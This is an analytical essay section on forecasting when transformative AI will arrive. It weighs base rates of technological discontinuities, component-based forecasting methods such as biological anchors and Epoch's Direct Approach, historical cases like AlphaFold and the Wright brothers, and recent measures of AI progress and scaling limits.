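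Jumps were much more common in features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures of how well it does its job. The 16 product features had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 measures had 0.7. Six measures of product performance had only two jumps in total, neither of them large. Human-level AI is a standard of broad performance, so this is a weak reason to expect fewer jumps on the way to it than the overall rate suggests. The reason is weak because features are also easier to measure, so the researchers may have found more of their jumps.

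### A less selective sample

To estimate how common jumps are in technology generally, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors weren't looking for jumps. He read briefly about each one and judged whether its history contained a jump. He thought 19 probably had one, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He rated the probable or possible jump as big in 12 of the 50 technologies (24%), including aviation, printing, radar and aluminium production.

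Sempere guessed that about a third of these 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust discontinuity. That would leave four in 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%. He also calculated the average wait for the first big jump, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. It was 88 years, which implies roughly a 1% chance each year for a technology that has such a jump at some point. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives about a 0.1% chance each year for any given technology.

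AI Impacts' average is also about 0.1% a year, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, which raises its rate, and followed some of them through thousands of years without one, which lowers it. Sempere left out printing because its history is so long, and his average covers only technologies that had a jump.

An AI Impacts researcher replied that the two projects had measured different things. The 32% was the share of strong candidates that were confirmed by close study, while Sempere had started from technologies in general. AI Impacts had also investigated eight of his 50 technologies. He had called seven of them plausibly big discontinuities and one a possible medium one, while AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. The researcher thought that even this rate might be too high for a single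 technology, since a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies and counts as discontinuous if any one of them jumps.

Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to settle much. If a third of such judgements would survive, exactly two of eight surviving would be about as likely as exactly three. He also checked whether broad categories had more big jumps than narrow ones in his data, and found 24% for both.

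Sempere's judgements are much less reliable than measured trends, and someone interested in jumps may see too many of them. But measured trends are biased too, because they leave out technologies without good records. For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity at some point, at about 2% a year if it happens at all. He admitted he had no principled way to make this adjustment.

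A critic pointed out that the chance of a jump at some point in a field's history shouldn't be used as the chance of a jump just as AI reaches human level, since a 24% chance over the whole history is compatible with a chance below 5% at one particular stage. The critic also expected fewer surprises in a field where many people were already looking for improvements. The first point is clearly right, but it matters less for whether AI's slow early progress predicts its later pace, because a jump decades before human level would also make a forecast based on that progress wrong.

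### Image recognition and chess

AI Impacts applied the same measure to two AI trends, one of which included AlexNet's victory in 2012, and found no ten-year discontinuity in either.

According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, every team in the 2010 and 2011 contests mislabelled at least 25% of the photographs, while AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% in 2012. (The often-quoted 15.3% is for a version trained on extra data.) The winning error rate had fallen by roughly 2.4 percentage points between the first two contests, to about 26%. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points, which was about four years of progress at the earlier rate and put it about three years ahead of the trend.

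This result is fragile because the "past trend" consists of two contests. If the 2011 winner had improved by only half a point, AlexNet's victory would have been a discontinuity of about 18 years. The measurement shows that AlexNet wasn't centuries ahead of its rivals, but it can't show how unusual the result was compared with decades of work on vision.

Chess has a much longer record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the ratings of the best programs from 1984 to 2018 never jumped by more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The most noticeable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress and stood out only because progress was otherwise so regular. The earlier page on AGI puts the jump at just over five years and dates it to 2007, but both figures are small.

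Progress in chess was smooth, but chess programs always had fast computers. If a shortage of computing power held back the rest of AI, chess is poor evidence that other abilities will also improve smoothly.

### Changes of slope

A discontinuity is a single step above the trend. A slow trend can also end when progress speeds up and stays faster. This can make a forecast just as wrong, even if no single record arrives ten years ahead of the trend.

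The land speed record, for example, rose by 1.8 miles an hour each year before jet-propelled cars arrived and by 164 miles an hour each year afterwards. Yet when AI Impacts compared each record with a single trend through all the earlier ones, it found no jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The new records came so quickly that each one raised the average rate used to judge the next.

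The printing press had a similar effect. Book production in Western Europe doubled about every 104 years before the press and every 43 years afterwards. The number of books also jumped after printing began, but not by much more than it had in nearby centuries, so Grace considers the faster growth the clearer effect.

Grace noticed a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, so a jump may signal more fast progress. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The sample is also selective, so 15 in 38 can't be used as a base rate for technology in general.

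Image recognition fits this pattern better than it fits a single large jump. The winning ImageNet error rate fell by roughly 9% of its value from 2010 to 2011. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives 15.3% for 2012 and 4.5% for 2015, an average fall of about a third each year. AlexNet's 2012 result was only three years ahead of trend, but the faster yearly improvement that followed was the more important change.

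One critic of these studies goes further and argues that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is almost useless, because investigators can usually find some measure that rose smoothly. Only a few specialists may have known about that measure, and the development was still sudden for everyone else. This is a fair warning against taking too much comfort from a smooth curve, but the curve could still have been useful to a forecaster who was watching it at the time.

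### Protein structure prediction

Predicting the shapes of proteins is a recent example from AI of a slow trend that broke. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so biologists have long wanted to calculate it from the amino acid sequence.

Since 1994, researchers who predict protein shapes have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP. Teams receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published. The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and roughly measures how much of the chain a prediction puts in the right place. Researchers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result.

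The hardest category contains proteins with no similar known structure to copy. From 2006 to 2016, the best team's median score in this category stayed around 40 or below, with no clear upward trend. In 2018 AlphaFold, from Google's AI company DeepMind, scored nearly 60. In 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold scored 87, and its median across all categories was 92.4.

AI Impacts' method works poorly on a flat trend, because any improvement equals infinitely many years of progress at a rate of zero. Suppose instead that a forecaster in 2016 generously credited the field with five points of progress over the previous decade. AlphaFold's gain of about 19 points in 2018 would then equal 38 years of progress in two, a discontinuity of 36 years. The gain of about 28 points in 2020 would be a discontinuity of 54 years at the old rate, but only about one year at the rate from 2016 to 2018. These figures are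 rough, because each contest uses different proteins and some sets are harder than others.

The available data had been growing during the flat years. Laboratories had been adding structures to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971, and the 2020 system learned from about 170,000 of them. Cheaper DNA sequencing had also produced huge collections of protein sequences. When two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so a program can compare many related sequences to work out which parts are probably close together.

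Around 2011, researchers found better statistical ways to distinguish parts of a protein that touch from parts that only seem linked because both touch a third. They then applied the kind of deep neural networks that had succeeded with images. At CASP, the best precision in predicting which parts touch rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016. A forecaster following this narrower measure could have seen progress two years before AlphaFold's first win, while the scores for whole structures still looked poor.

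Computing power seems to have been less of an obstacle by then. DeepMind trained the 2020 system for a few weeks on hardware it compared to 100 to 200 graphics chips, a modest amount for a large company. The structures and sequences were public, and other teams had read about the 2018 system, but they still finished far behind in 2020. The maturing data and methods made a breakthrough much more likely, but they don't explain why one team was so far ahead.

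## Forecasting a breakthrough from its inputs, and the case that it cannot be dated

A forecaster who saw the contact scores at CASP rising still couldn't have worked out the year of AlphaFold's first win. Some forecasters think they can get closer to a date by listing what an invention needs and estimating when each item will be good enough. Others think the timing of a breakthrough is nearly always unknowable, even to the people about to make it.

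### Six steps and an invented example

If an invention tends to appear fairly soon after its last missing component matures, a forecaster can try to date it in six steps:

1. List the enabling technologies the invention needs.
2. Identify the limiting component.
3. Estimate the level this component has to reach.
4. Project its trend to that level, as a spread of dates that widens with distance.
5. Add a lag for somebody to make the invention work.
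6. Lower the result to allow for having named the wrong component.

Suppose a forecaster expects the limiting component to reach the required level between 2030 and 2039, with each year equally likely. In each year after the component is ready, there is a 10% chance that somebody makes the breakthrough. If the component is ready in 2030, there are ten chances by the end of 2040, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If it is ready only in 2039, there is one chance, and the probability is 10%. Averaged over all ten possible years, the probability of a breakthrough by the end of 2040 is 41%.

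The forecaster then admits there is a 50% chance that they picked the wrong component. If the breakthrough can't happen by 2040 when the component is wrong, the forecast falls to 21%.

| Change to the example | Chance by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|
| None, and the component is certainly the right one | 41% |
| The yearly chance after the threshold is 20% | 64% |
| The yearly chance after the threshold is 5% | 24% |
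| The invention also needs a second component, with the same spread of dates | 31% |
| The component matures five years later than expected | 13% |
| The component has a 50% chance of being the wrong one | 21% |

The yearly chance of 10% is high. The delays on Brian Potter's list of inventions imply about 2 to 4.5% a year, which would reduce the 41% to between 10% and 22%.

The discount for a wrong component also leaves the forecast without a median date. The breakthrough would otherwise become more likely than not by the end of 2042, but the discount puts half of the probability on a case in which the component's progress is irrelevant. A forecaster who still wants to give a median date has to estimate the timing in that case separately, and the trend can't be used to do so.

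### How quickly the error grows

Researchers have tested trend projection better than the other steps. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that were clearly getting cheaper. For each past year, they forecast later costs from the few years of data before it and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

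Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by its usual amount plus a random shock. The shocks add up, so one bad year shifts the whole future path. If a forecaster estimates the usual change from the last *m* yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error, measured in units of a typical squared shock, is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*).

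The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/*m* term comes from misjudging the usual rate. The second term is larger whenever the forecast covers more years than the data. With five yearly changes as data, the typical error is about 1.5 shocks after one year, 8 after ten and 14 after twenty. With 33 yearly changes, the twenty-year error is only about 6.

Real errors were larger than this because good and bad years tended to come in runs. That roughly doubled the squared errors, but across 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years, they grew with time much as the formula predicts. Beyond about eleven years, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

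An error in forecasting a component's cost becomes an error in dating the invention that depends on it. Suppose an invention needs a component to become ten times cheaper, and the component's price behaves as solar module prices did up to 2013, falling by about 10% a year with a typical shock of 15%. The central forecast is 23 years. But Farmer and Lafond's corrected formula, fitted to 33 yearly changes, gives a one-in-six chance that the price is low enough after 14 years and a five-in-six chance only after about 43. The range extends further on the late side because the forecast error grows with time. The late end is also well beyond the twenty years over which they tested the formula.

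This is close to the best case, because the component has a long, fairly steady record. The selection of technologies also makes the method look slightly better than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, and they dropped 13 that weren't clearly improving, including nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. A forecaster in the 1960s might well have named cheap nuclear power as a maturing component. Experts did no better in that case, since their forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

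### Brain emulation as a list of parts

Copying a particular brain suits this method unusually well, because people can say what it requires without first understanding intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap, after an Oxford workshop of specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. Engineers would have to scan a brain in enough detail, turn the scan into a model of how its cells behave, and run the model on a computer. Forecasters can track progress on each step separately. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that emulation, unlike AI, looked achievable by extending existing technologies.

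The difficulty is in the third step, because nobody knows how much detail is enough. The roadmap puts the computing power needed at about 10¹⁸ operations per second if modelling the neurons' electrical spikes is enough, and at about 10²⁵ if the model must also include the chemistry inside the cells. Even if computing power doubled every year, getting from the first figure to the second would take about 23 years.

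Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated when brain emulation might arrive. The Monte Carlo model picks random values for uncertain inputs (the computing required, funding, scanning technology and the state of neuroscience), calculates the resulting date, and repeats this many times to get a range of dates. Sandberg found a significant chance that emulation arrives before 2064, if it is possible at all. The technology most responsible for the delay varied. Early emulations tended to be simple, while late ones were more likely to have been delayed by a lack of computing power.

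So even with an agreed list of parts, a forecaster may not know which one is limiting. The list can also change. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews recording living brain activity separately from mapping brain structure and from modelling. The roundworm *C. elegans* shows why a map alone isn't enough. Biologists published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, but the map didn't show how strongly each connection acts, so they couldn't simply run it as a program. Someone who in 1980 had named the wiring map as the limiting component for a simulated worm would have dated the map roughly right but expected the simulation far too early.

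### Compute as the limiting component

There is no agreed list of the inputs that engineered AI needs. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, listed what could speed AI up or slow it down instead of extrapolating a single trend. Their accelerators included more hardware, better algorithms, massive datasets, progress in neuroscience and psychology, and economic incentives. The things that could slow AI down were the end of Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip), a shortage of easy discoveries, the collapse of society, and a decision not to build it. It was a good list, and AlexNet combined the first three accelerators that same year. But they did not specify how much of each input was needed, so the list covers only the first of the six steps.

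Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, went much further in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. "TAI" is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She took compute as the limiting component and estimated how much it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Her lowest estimate, about 10²⁴ operations, treats training as one human upbringing, in which a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 10⁹ seconds (32 years). Her highest, about 10⁴¹, counts all the brain activity during evolution. She gave most of the weight to figures in between, for training a neural network of roughly the brain's size. She then projected the price of compute, the efficiency of algorithms and the size of budgets, and got a median arrival date of about 2050.

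Two years later she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had lowered her bar for what counted as transformative and thought that less demanding training might be enough. The ten-year shift came largely from a change in the required level, which data on chip prices could not have settled.

Yudkowsky attacked the same step in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts. Brains and machines use energy differently, and he thinks they use calculation differently too, so the amount a brain needs is almost no guide to the amount a machine would need. Cotra could reply that calculation is much closer to thinking than electricity is, and that she has already conceded much of his point, since her range spans seventeen orders of magnitude because she doesn't know how much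 machine calculation would match the brain's. But with a range that wide, the date depends heavily on how much weight each estimate gets, which is her judgement.

GPT-4 was a rough test of Cotra's lowest estimate. It was trained with about twenty times that much compute, and no industrial revolution followed. This counts against the simplest version of the idea but barely affects her median, because she had given the lowest estimate little weight.

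### A test of writing in place of a brain

Epoch AI tried to estimate the required compute from language models themselves. Its Direct Approach, from 2023, counts AI as transformative when it can write scientific papers that an expert can hardly tell from real ones. A language model learns by predicting text, and its errors shrink predictably as its training compute grows. The smaller the errors, the more text a judge has to read before spotting the machine. Epoch could therefore extrapolate to the amount of compute at which a model's papers would meet that standard.

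Epoch guessed that "enough" is between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens (word fragments). A typical paper has about 5,600. Epoch also guessed that a human judge needs about 53 times as much text as a perfect one. At around 21,000 tokens, the middle of the first range on a log scale, the model would therefore have to avoid detection by a perfect judge for about 400 tokens. Both guesses came from internal polls.

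Epoch regards the answer as a soft upper bound, since other ways to automate good reasoning may need less computation than imitating human writing. It therefore shrank the estimates towards 10²⁵ operations, about the size of the largest training run at the time. For example, a requirement of 10³² became 10³⁰. It also lowered the chance of the smallest requirements, because people had already trained models with that much computation and none had been transformative.

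With growth in budgets, hardware and algorithms added, the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and 90% by 2084. The late tail is long because the model limits both the share of world output that anyone will spend on a training run and how far algorithms can improve. If fast growth doesn't reach the required level within a couple of decades, further progress towards it is slow.

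Epoch AI says these figures aren't its authors' considered view, and the model's revision history is a good reason to believe that. In July 2023 Epoch replaced a staff poll with a measurement from computer vision as the basis for algorithmic progress. In August it fixed an error that had made the requirement far too low in a small share of simulations. In October it revised the growth of investment and algorithms again. Until January 2024 it also assumed that transformative AI would arrive by 2100, which alone would raise the 57% for 2030 to 63%. One input still looks wrong. The model's description gives the growth in training spending as 146 to 246% a year, but the historical range it cites is 26 to 151%. Epoch may have reported multipliers of 1.46 to 2.46 as percentage increases.

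None of this is unusual for a model of this kind, and Epoch deserves credit for publishing the changes. The larger problem is that the model has transformative AI arriving in the same year as the compute, and includes no discount for the possibility that compute is the wrong component. Anyone who gave that possibility a 50% chance, and thought transformative AI would not arrive by 2030 if it were true, would have to halve the 57%.

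The test may also be too easy, because a paper can read exactly like a real one and report an experiment that nobody did. If research is transformative because of its discoveries, convincing text may come well before transformative research.

### Right about what, wrong about when

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, accepts that people can often foresee inventions, but argues in *Timing Technology* that they can very rarely predict when those inventions will arrive.

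Branwen's main case is the MIT Media Lab, which Stewart Brand described in a 1988 book. When Branwen read it three decades later, he recognised ordinary life in the 1990s and 2000s throughout. The lab's researchers kept returning to the idea of a pocket-sized computer, and the company General Magic had almost the same vision around the same time. But for years the phones were laughably bad. Branwen quotes someone who expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and "was disappointed over and over again" until adoption suddenly soared. The success went mainly to Apple and Google, and hardly anyone in Brand's book got rich from having predicted it.

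The second case is virtual reality. People foresaw it in the 1950s, more than half a century before they had adequate screens or computers. Jaron Lanier, one of its pioneers, blames the delay on the cost of components, especially sensors, displays and batteries, which fits the missing-component view. But Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, says that somebody could have built his headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, or in 2008 for about $500, and that nobody was paying attention. If he is right, the parts were already available, and all that was missing was someone to build the headset.

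Luckey also explains why asking researchers doesn't help much. Researchers had known about the defects of the old headsets for decades, but few people want to publish a paper concluding that their subject is useless for now and that they should not have a job for the next twenty years.

Branwen's example from AI is a bigger problem for the six steps. In 1970 the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll in which most of his colleagues expected human-level AI in 10 to 100 years, with "fair agreement that the chief obstacles are not hardware limitations". Branwen thinks the success of deep learning shows that their hardware fell short by a factor of at least a million. If he is right, the people best placed to identify the limiting component got it wrong. This is only one case, but it makes a 50% discount look reasonable.

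I think Branwen's argument proves less about forecasting than it does about business, though. 

Launching five years too early can bankrupt a company, but an error of five years is a good result for a thirty-year forecast. Branwen himself says that Moore's law can gauge overall timing "to within a decade or so". His cases are also ideas that eventually worked, which leaves out forecasts of things that never came, so forecasters have probably been right about what would be invented less often than he suggests.

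Because the date is unknown, he advises society to keep retrying failed ideas, less often as failures accumulate, but never to stop completely. Somebody is then likely to be trying when the components become good enough, which would also shorten the lag in the fifth step.

### Inventors who misjudged their own nearness

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that confident predictions about the timing of a big development are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. He argues that not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty, so even leading inventors can't sense how close they are. Everyone else is even less able to tell, because the date depends on what the best-informed people know.

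His first example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. We know this from Wright's own account in a November 1908 speech in Paris, which *Great Aviation Quotes* reproduces. He added that the shock of being wrong had made him avoid all predictions since. Wright was recalling the remark seven years later, after he had succeeded and when the story made a good joke.

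The second half of the joke wasn't true. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, dated 1 January 1908, Wright said he still held to his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve flight independently. Twelve days later Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit in France, and in 1909 Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel. It is arguable whether they had solved it independently, since Blériot's aeroplane twisted its wings for control much as the Wrights' did. Either way, Wright's confidence is a second piece of evidence for Yudkowsky, and it is better than the first because Wright wrote it down at the time.

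The other example is Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. Yudkowsky says that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The figure appears to come from the physicist Leo Szilard, who recalled that Fermi called it a "remote possibility" and, when asked what he meant, said ten per cent. If something given a ten per cent chance happens once, that is only weak evidence that the estimate was wrong. The estimate also depended on whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. Physicists could measure this, and within a couple of months they had evidence that it releases some. Yudkowsky believes that Fermi later said a chain reaction was fifty years away, but he didn't keep the citation, so that claim is best left out.

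Both stories are about how near an invention felt to its inventor, so they are strong evidence against asking experts for a date but weaker evidence against measuring inputs. In 1901, someone who compared engines with bird muscle, and ignored how the Wrights felt about their disappointing glider, would have been more hopeful than Wilbur was. Nuclear energy is a harder case for measuring inputs, because forecasters had no component to plot until fission was discovered at the end of 1938.

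Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had mostly agreed that human-level AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure nobody could do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them, and the other was a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50 to 60%. Within months a system reached about 70%, and by the end of 2019 language models had reached about 90%. This progress surprised a specialist. Putting away the dishes is still a fair challenge for robots.

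### What a component forecast can still give

A forecast from inputs is most believable when a slow or expensive version of the invention already works. The Bakers foresaw their dictation program almost four years ahead, longer than Yudkowsky's year or two, because their speech recogniser already worked on a mainframe and they knew its main fault was slowness. Moravec had no working version of human-level AI, even a slow one, so he couldn't date its arrival from his fairly good hardware forecast.

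When no working version of an invention exists, the method is better at ruling out early dates than at setting a latest date. If the invention clearly can't work until a component reaches some level of performance, and the component is twenty years from that level, the forecaster has a reason not to expect the invention next year. But better algorithms can lower the required level, as they did for chess. Once the component is ready, the method puts no limit on how much longer the invention might take.

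The forecaster can at least say beforehand what would change the forecast. Yudkowsky expects people to argue about any sign that human-level AI is near, and he is probably right, but people who have already written down what a sign would mean find it harder to explain away. For a component forecast, the useful signs are a working version that is small or expensive, steady gains each time the component improves, and several teams getting close at once.

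If a threshold passes without a result, that is also evidence that the forecaster may have picked the wrong component. In the invented example, suppose the component is ready in 2030 and nobody has made the breakthrough by the end of 2040. Ten years without a breakthrough would have a 35% chance of happening if the component was the right one, and would be certain if it was the wrong one. The forecaster's confidence that it is the right component should therefore fall from 50% to 26%, and the chance of a breakthrough in 2041 from 5% to 2.6%.

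## Whether the recent fast pace will last

If AI's pace depends on inputs such as computing power, data and research effort, extrapolating from the fast years since 2024 is no safer than extrapolating from the slow decades was. Hanson's straight-line forecast missed most of the progress in language, partly because companies were about to buy far more computing power. A straight-line forecast from the last two years could overestimate progress if any of these inputs is about to grow more slowly.

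### The pace since 2024

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The earlier rate is less reliable because scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

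The change came at about the same time as reasoning models, which developers train by trial and reward to work through a problem before answering. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long it takes skilled people, and most of the tasks involve software. METR (2026) found that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, growing about 3.6-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the same data, puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year.

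METR can no longer measure the best models well, because they complete most of its tasks. Their estimated time horizons depend largely on the few long tasks that remain and the curve METR fits to them. When METR fixed a modelling mistake in March 2026, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less. At a growth rate of tenfold a year, 20% is only about five weeks of progress, so the shortage of long tasks is the bigger problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. One of the researchers behind the measure, writing for METR, says that a horizon isn't the length of time a model can work alone.

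The newest evidence comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. METR staff spent eleven weeks there in 2026, interviewed employees and saw results from unreleased models. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

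Epoch's public scores aren't enough to tell whether the whole field has sped up again. The best score rose by about 15 points a year both before and after GPT-5 appeared in August 2025. Dividing the data at GPT-5 Pro, released two months later, gives 13 points a year before and 18 after, up to June 2026. Too few models have set records to establish a change of this size.

The technology writer Ramez Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that some of Anthropic's gain was catching up. In September 2025 Anthropic's best public model was three points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 its Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in Epoch's table. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration becomes clear once the unreleased models are included.

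Outsiders can't check that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also says its estimate might be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

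### Work outside the tests

AI does worse at real work than on tests, which are tidier. Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of the tasks their AI systems can complete with 80% success in the companies' own research. His estimate was about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on test scores were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

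The choice of 80% matters a lot here. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) now succeed at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. An agent that fails about half the time is useful to someone who can quickly check its work, but it can't replace that person.

A 33-fold gap would also close quickly if horizons kept growing exponentially, in about two years and eight months at METR's long-run rate or about eighteen months at tenfold a year. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But four months is a short record, and over the seven months from March, OpenAI's success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

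METR's experiments with programmers also show a delay between test scores and useful work. Models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR has since found that newer models speed developers up, but it can't say by how much, because some developers refuse to do the work without AI.

Companies have adopted AI widely, though not necessarily deeply. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter, cites Stanford's AI Index as finding that 88% of organisations used AI in 2025. A company that uses a chatbot to draft emails presumably counts the same as one that has reorganised its business.

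The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that even software, which costs nothing to copy, usually takes twenty years or more to spread. He thinks reshaping an economy takes over fifty years. His best example is the self-driving car. In 1987 he saw a talk about one that drove on a German motorway. Nearly forty years later, the leading American company has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

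If Brooks is right, Hanson's measure of AI's share of the world economy could stay low for decades after the technology is ready. But slow adoption elsewhere needn't slow AI research, because AI companies are the first to use their own products. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents grew by 62% between September and October.

### How long the inputs can grow

Spending will probably be the first input to slow. Most of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute has come from budgets that rise 3.5-fold a year. If a training run costs $1 billion today, at that rate one would cost $525 billion in five years, close to Banyan Hill's figure of $582 billion for worldwide AI investment in 2025. In nine years, one would cost $79 trillion, well over half of the world's current annual output.

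Chips and electricity may set a limit sooner. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chip manufacturing | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10³¹ |

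These are central estimates with wide ranges around them. Electricity is the tightest constraint, but it still allows a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from that point, it would reach the electricity limit in early 2029. Recent growth has been slower, so it may reach the limit later.

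Human-written text could run out around the same time. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos and colleagues, 2024) estimates that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text and that developers will use it up sometime between 2026 and 2032. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At the usual growth of 2.5-fold a year, a training run would need all 300 trillion a little over three years later.

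Developers have already found partial substitutes. They filter text, generate examples, and train models on problems whose answers a program can check. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observed in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that the recent improvements had come largely without bigger training runs. But training on checkable answers works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and much human work doesn't have answers that a program can check.

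This kind of training was also cheap to expand at first but gets expensive as it grows, which is one reason to expect a slowdown. When it takes up 1% of a training budget, a developer can expand it tenfold and spend only 9% more in total. Once it takes up half the budget, another tenfold increase makes the whole run cost 5.5 times as much. *METR Time Horizons* therefore forecasts that progress will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written essays on AI and compute, also expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027.

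That forecast has done badly so far for 2026, and it is too early to judge for 2027. METR found Anthropic's pace still high in October, and it saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within twelve months. It has little confidence in the second finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

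The number of AI researchers grows much more slowly than computing power. If it keeps growing at 11.4% a year, the rate Davidson took from counts of papers, it will rise by about 70% in five years. Compute growing fivefold a year would increase more than 3,000-fold over the same period. Companies can pay to hire researchers away from each other, but training a new researcher takes years.

People can also choose to limit the inputs. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR was measuring at the time how much Anthropic itself had sped up.

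### Why the next few years get so much of the probability

A forecaster who treats each fixed percentage increase in compute as a trial should expect the chance of AI arriving each year to be highest while compute is growing fastest.

Suppose human-level AI needs somewhere between today's largest training run and one 10¹⁰ times larger, with each factor of ten equally likely to be enough. Suppose also that compute grows 5.2-fold a year until budgets stop outpacing the world economy and grow by only 3.5% a year. If chips keep giving 49% more performance per dollar each year, compute then grows about 1.54-fold a year, so the forecast depends on when budget growth slows.

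| Fast growth lasts | Chance within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ends now | 9% | 19% | 38% |
| 5 more years | 36% | 45% | 64% |
| 10 more years | 36% | 72% | 90% |

In the middle row, each of the first five years adds about 7 percentage points to the probability that human-level AI has arrived, and each later year adds about 2. If it hasn't arrived by the time growth slows, the forecaster should expect a long wait.

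The same reasoning applies to people who think human-level AI is far away. If compute keeps growing fast for five more years, a forecaster whose median date is 2050 must be spreading their estimate of the compute required over about fourteen factors of ten. They should still give a 25% chance that human-level AI arrives in those five years. Someone who gives only a few percent must either expect compute growth to slow sooner or think AI is held back by something other than compute.

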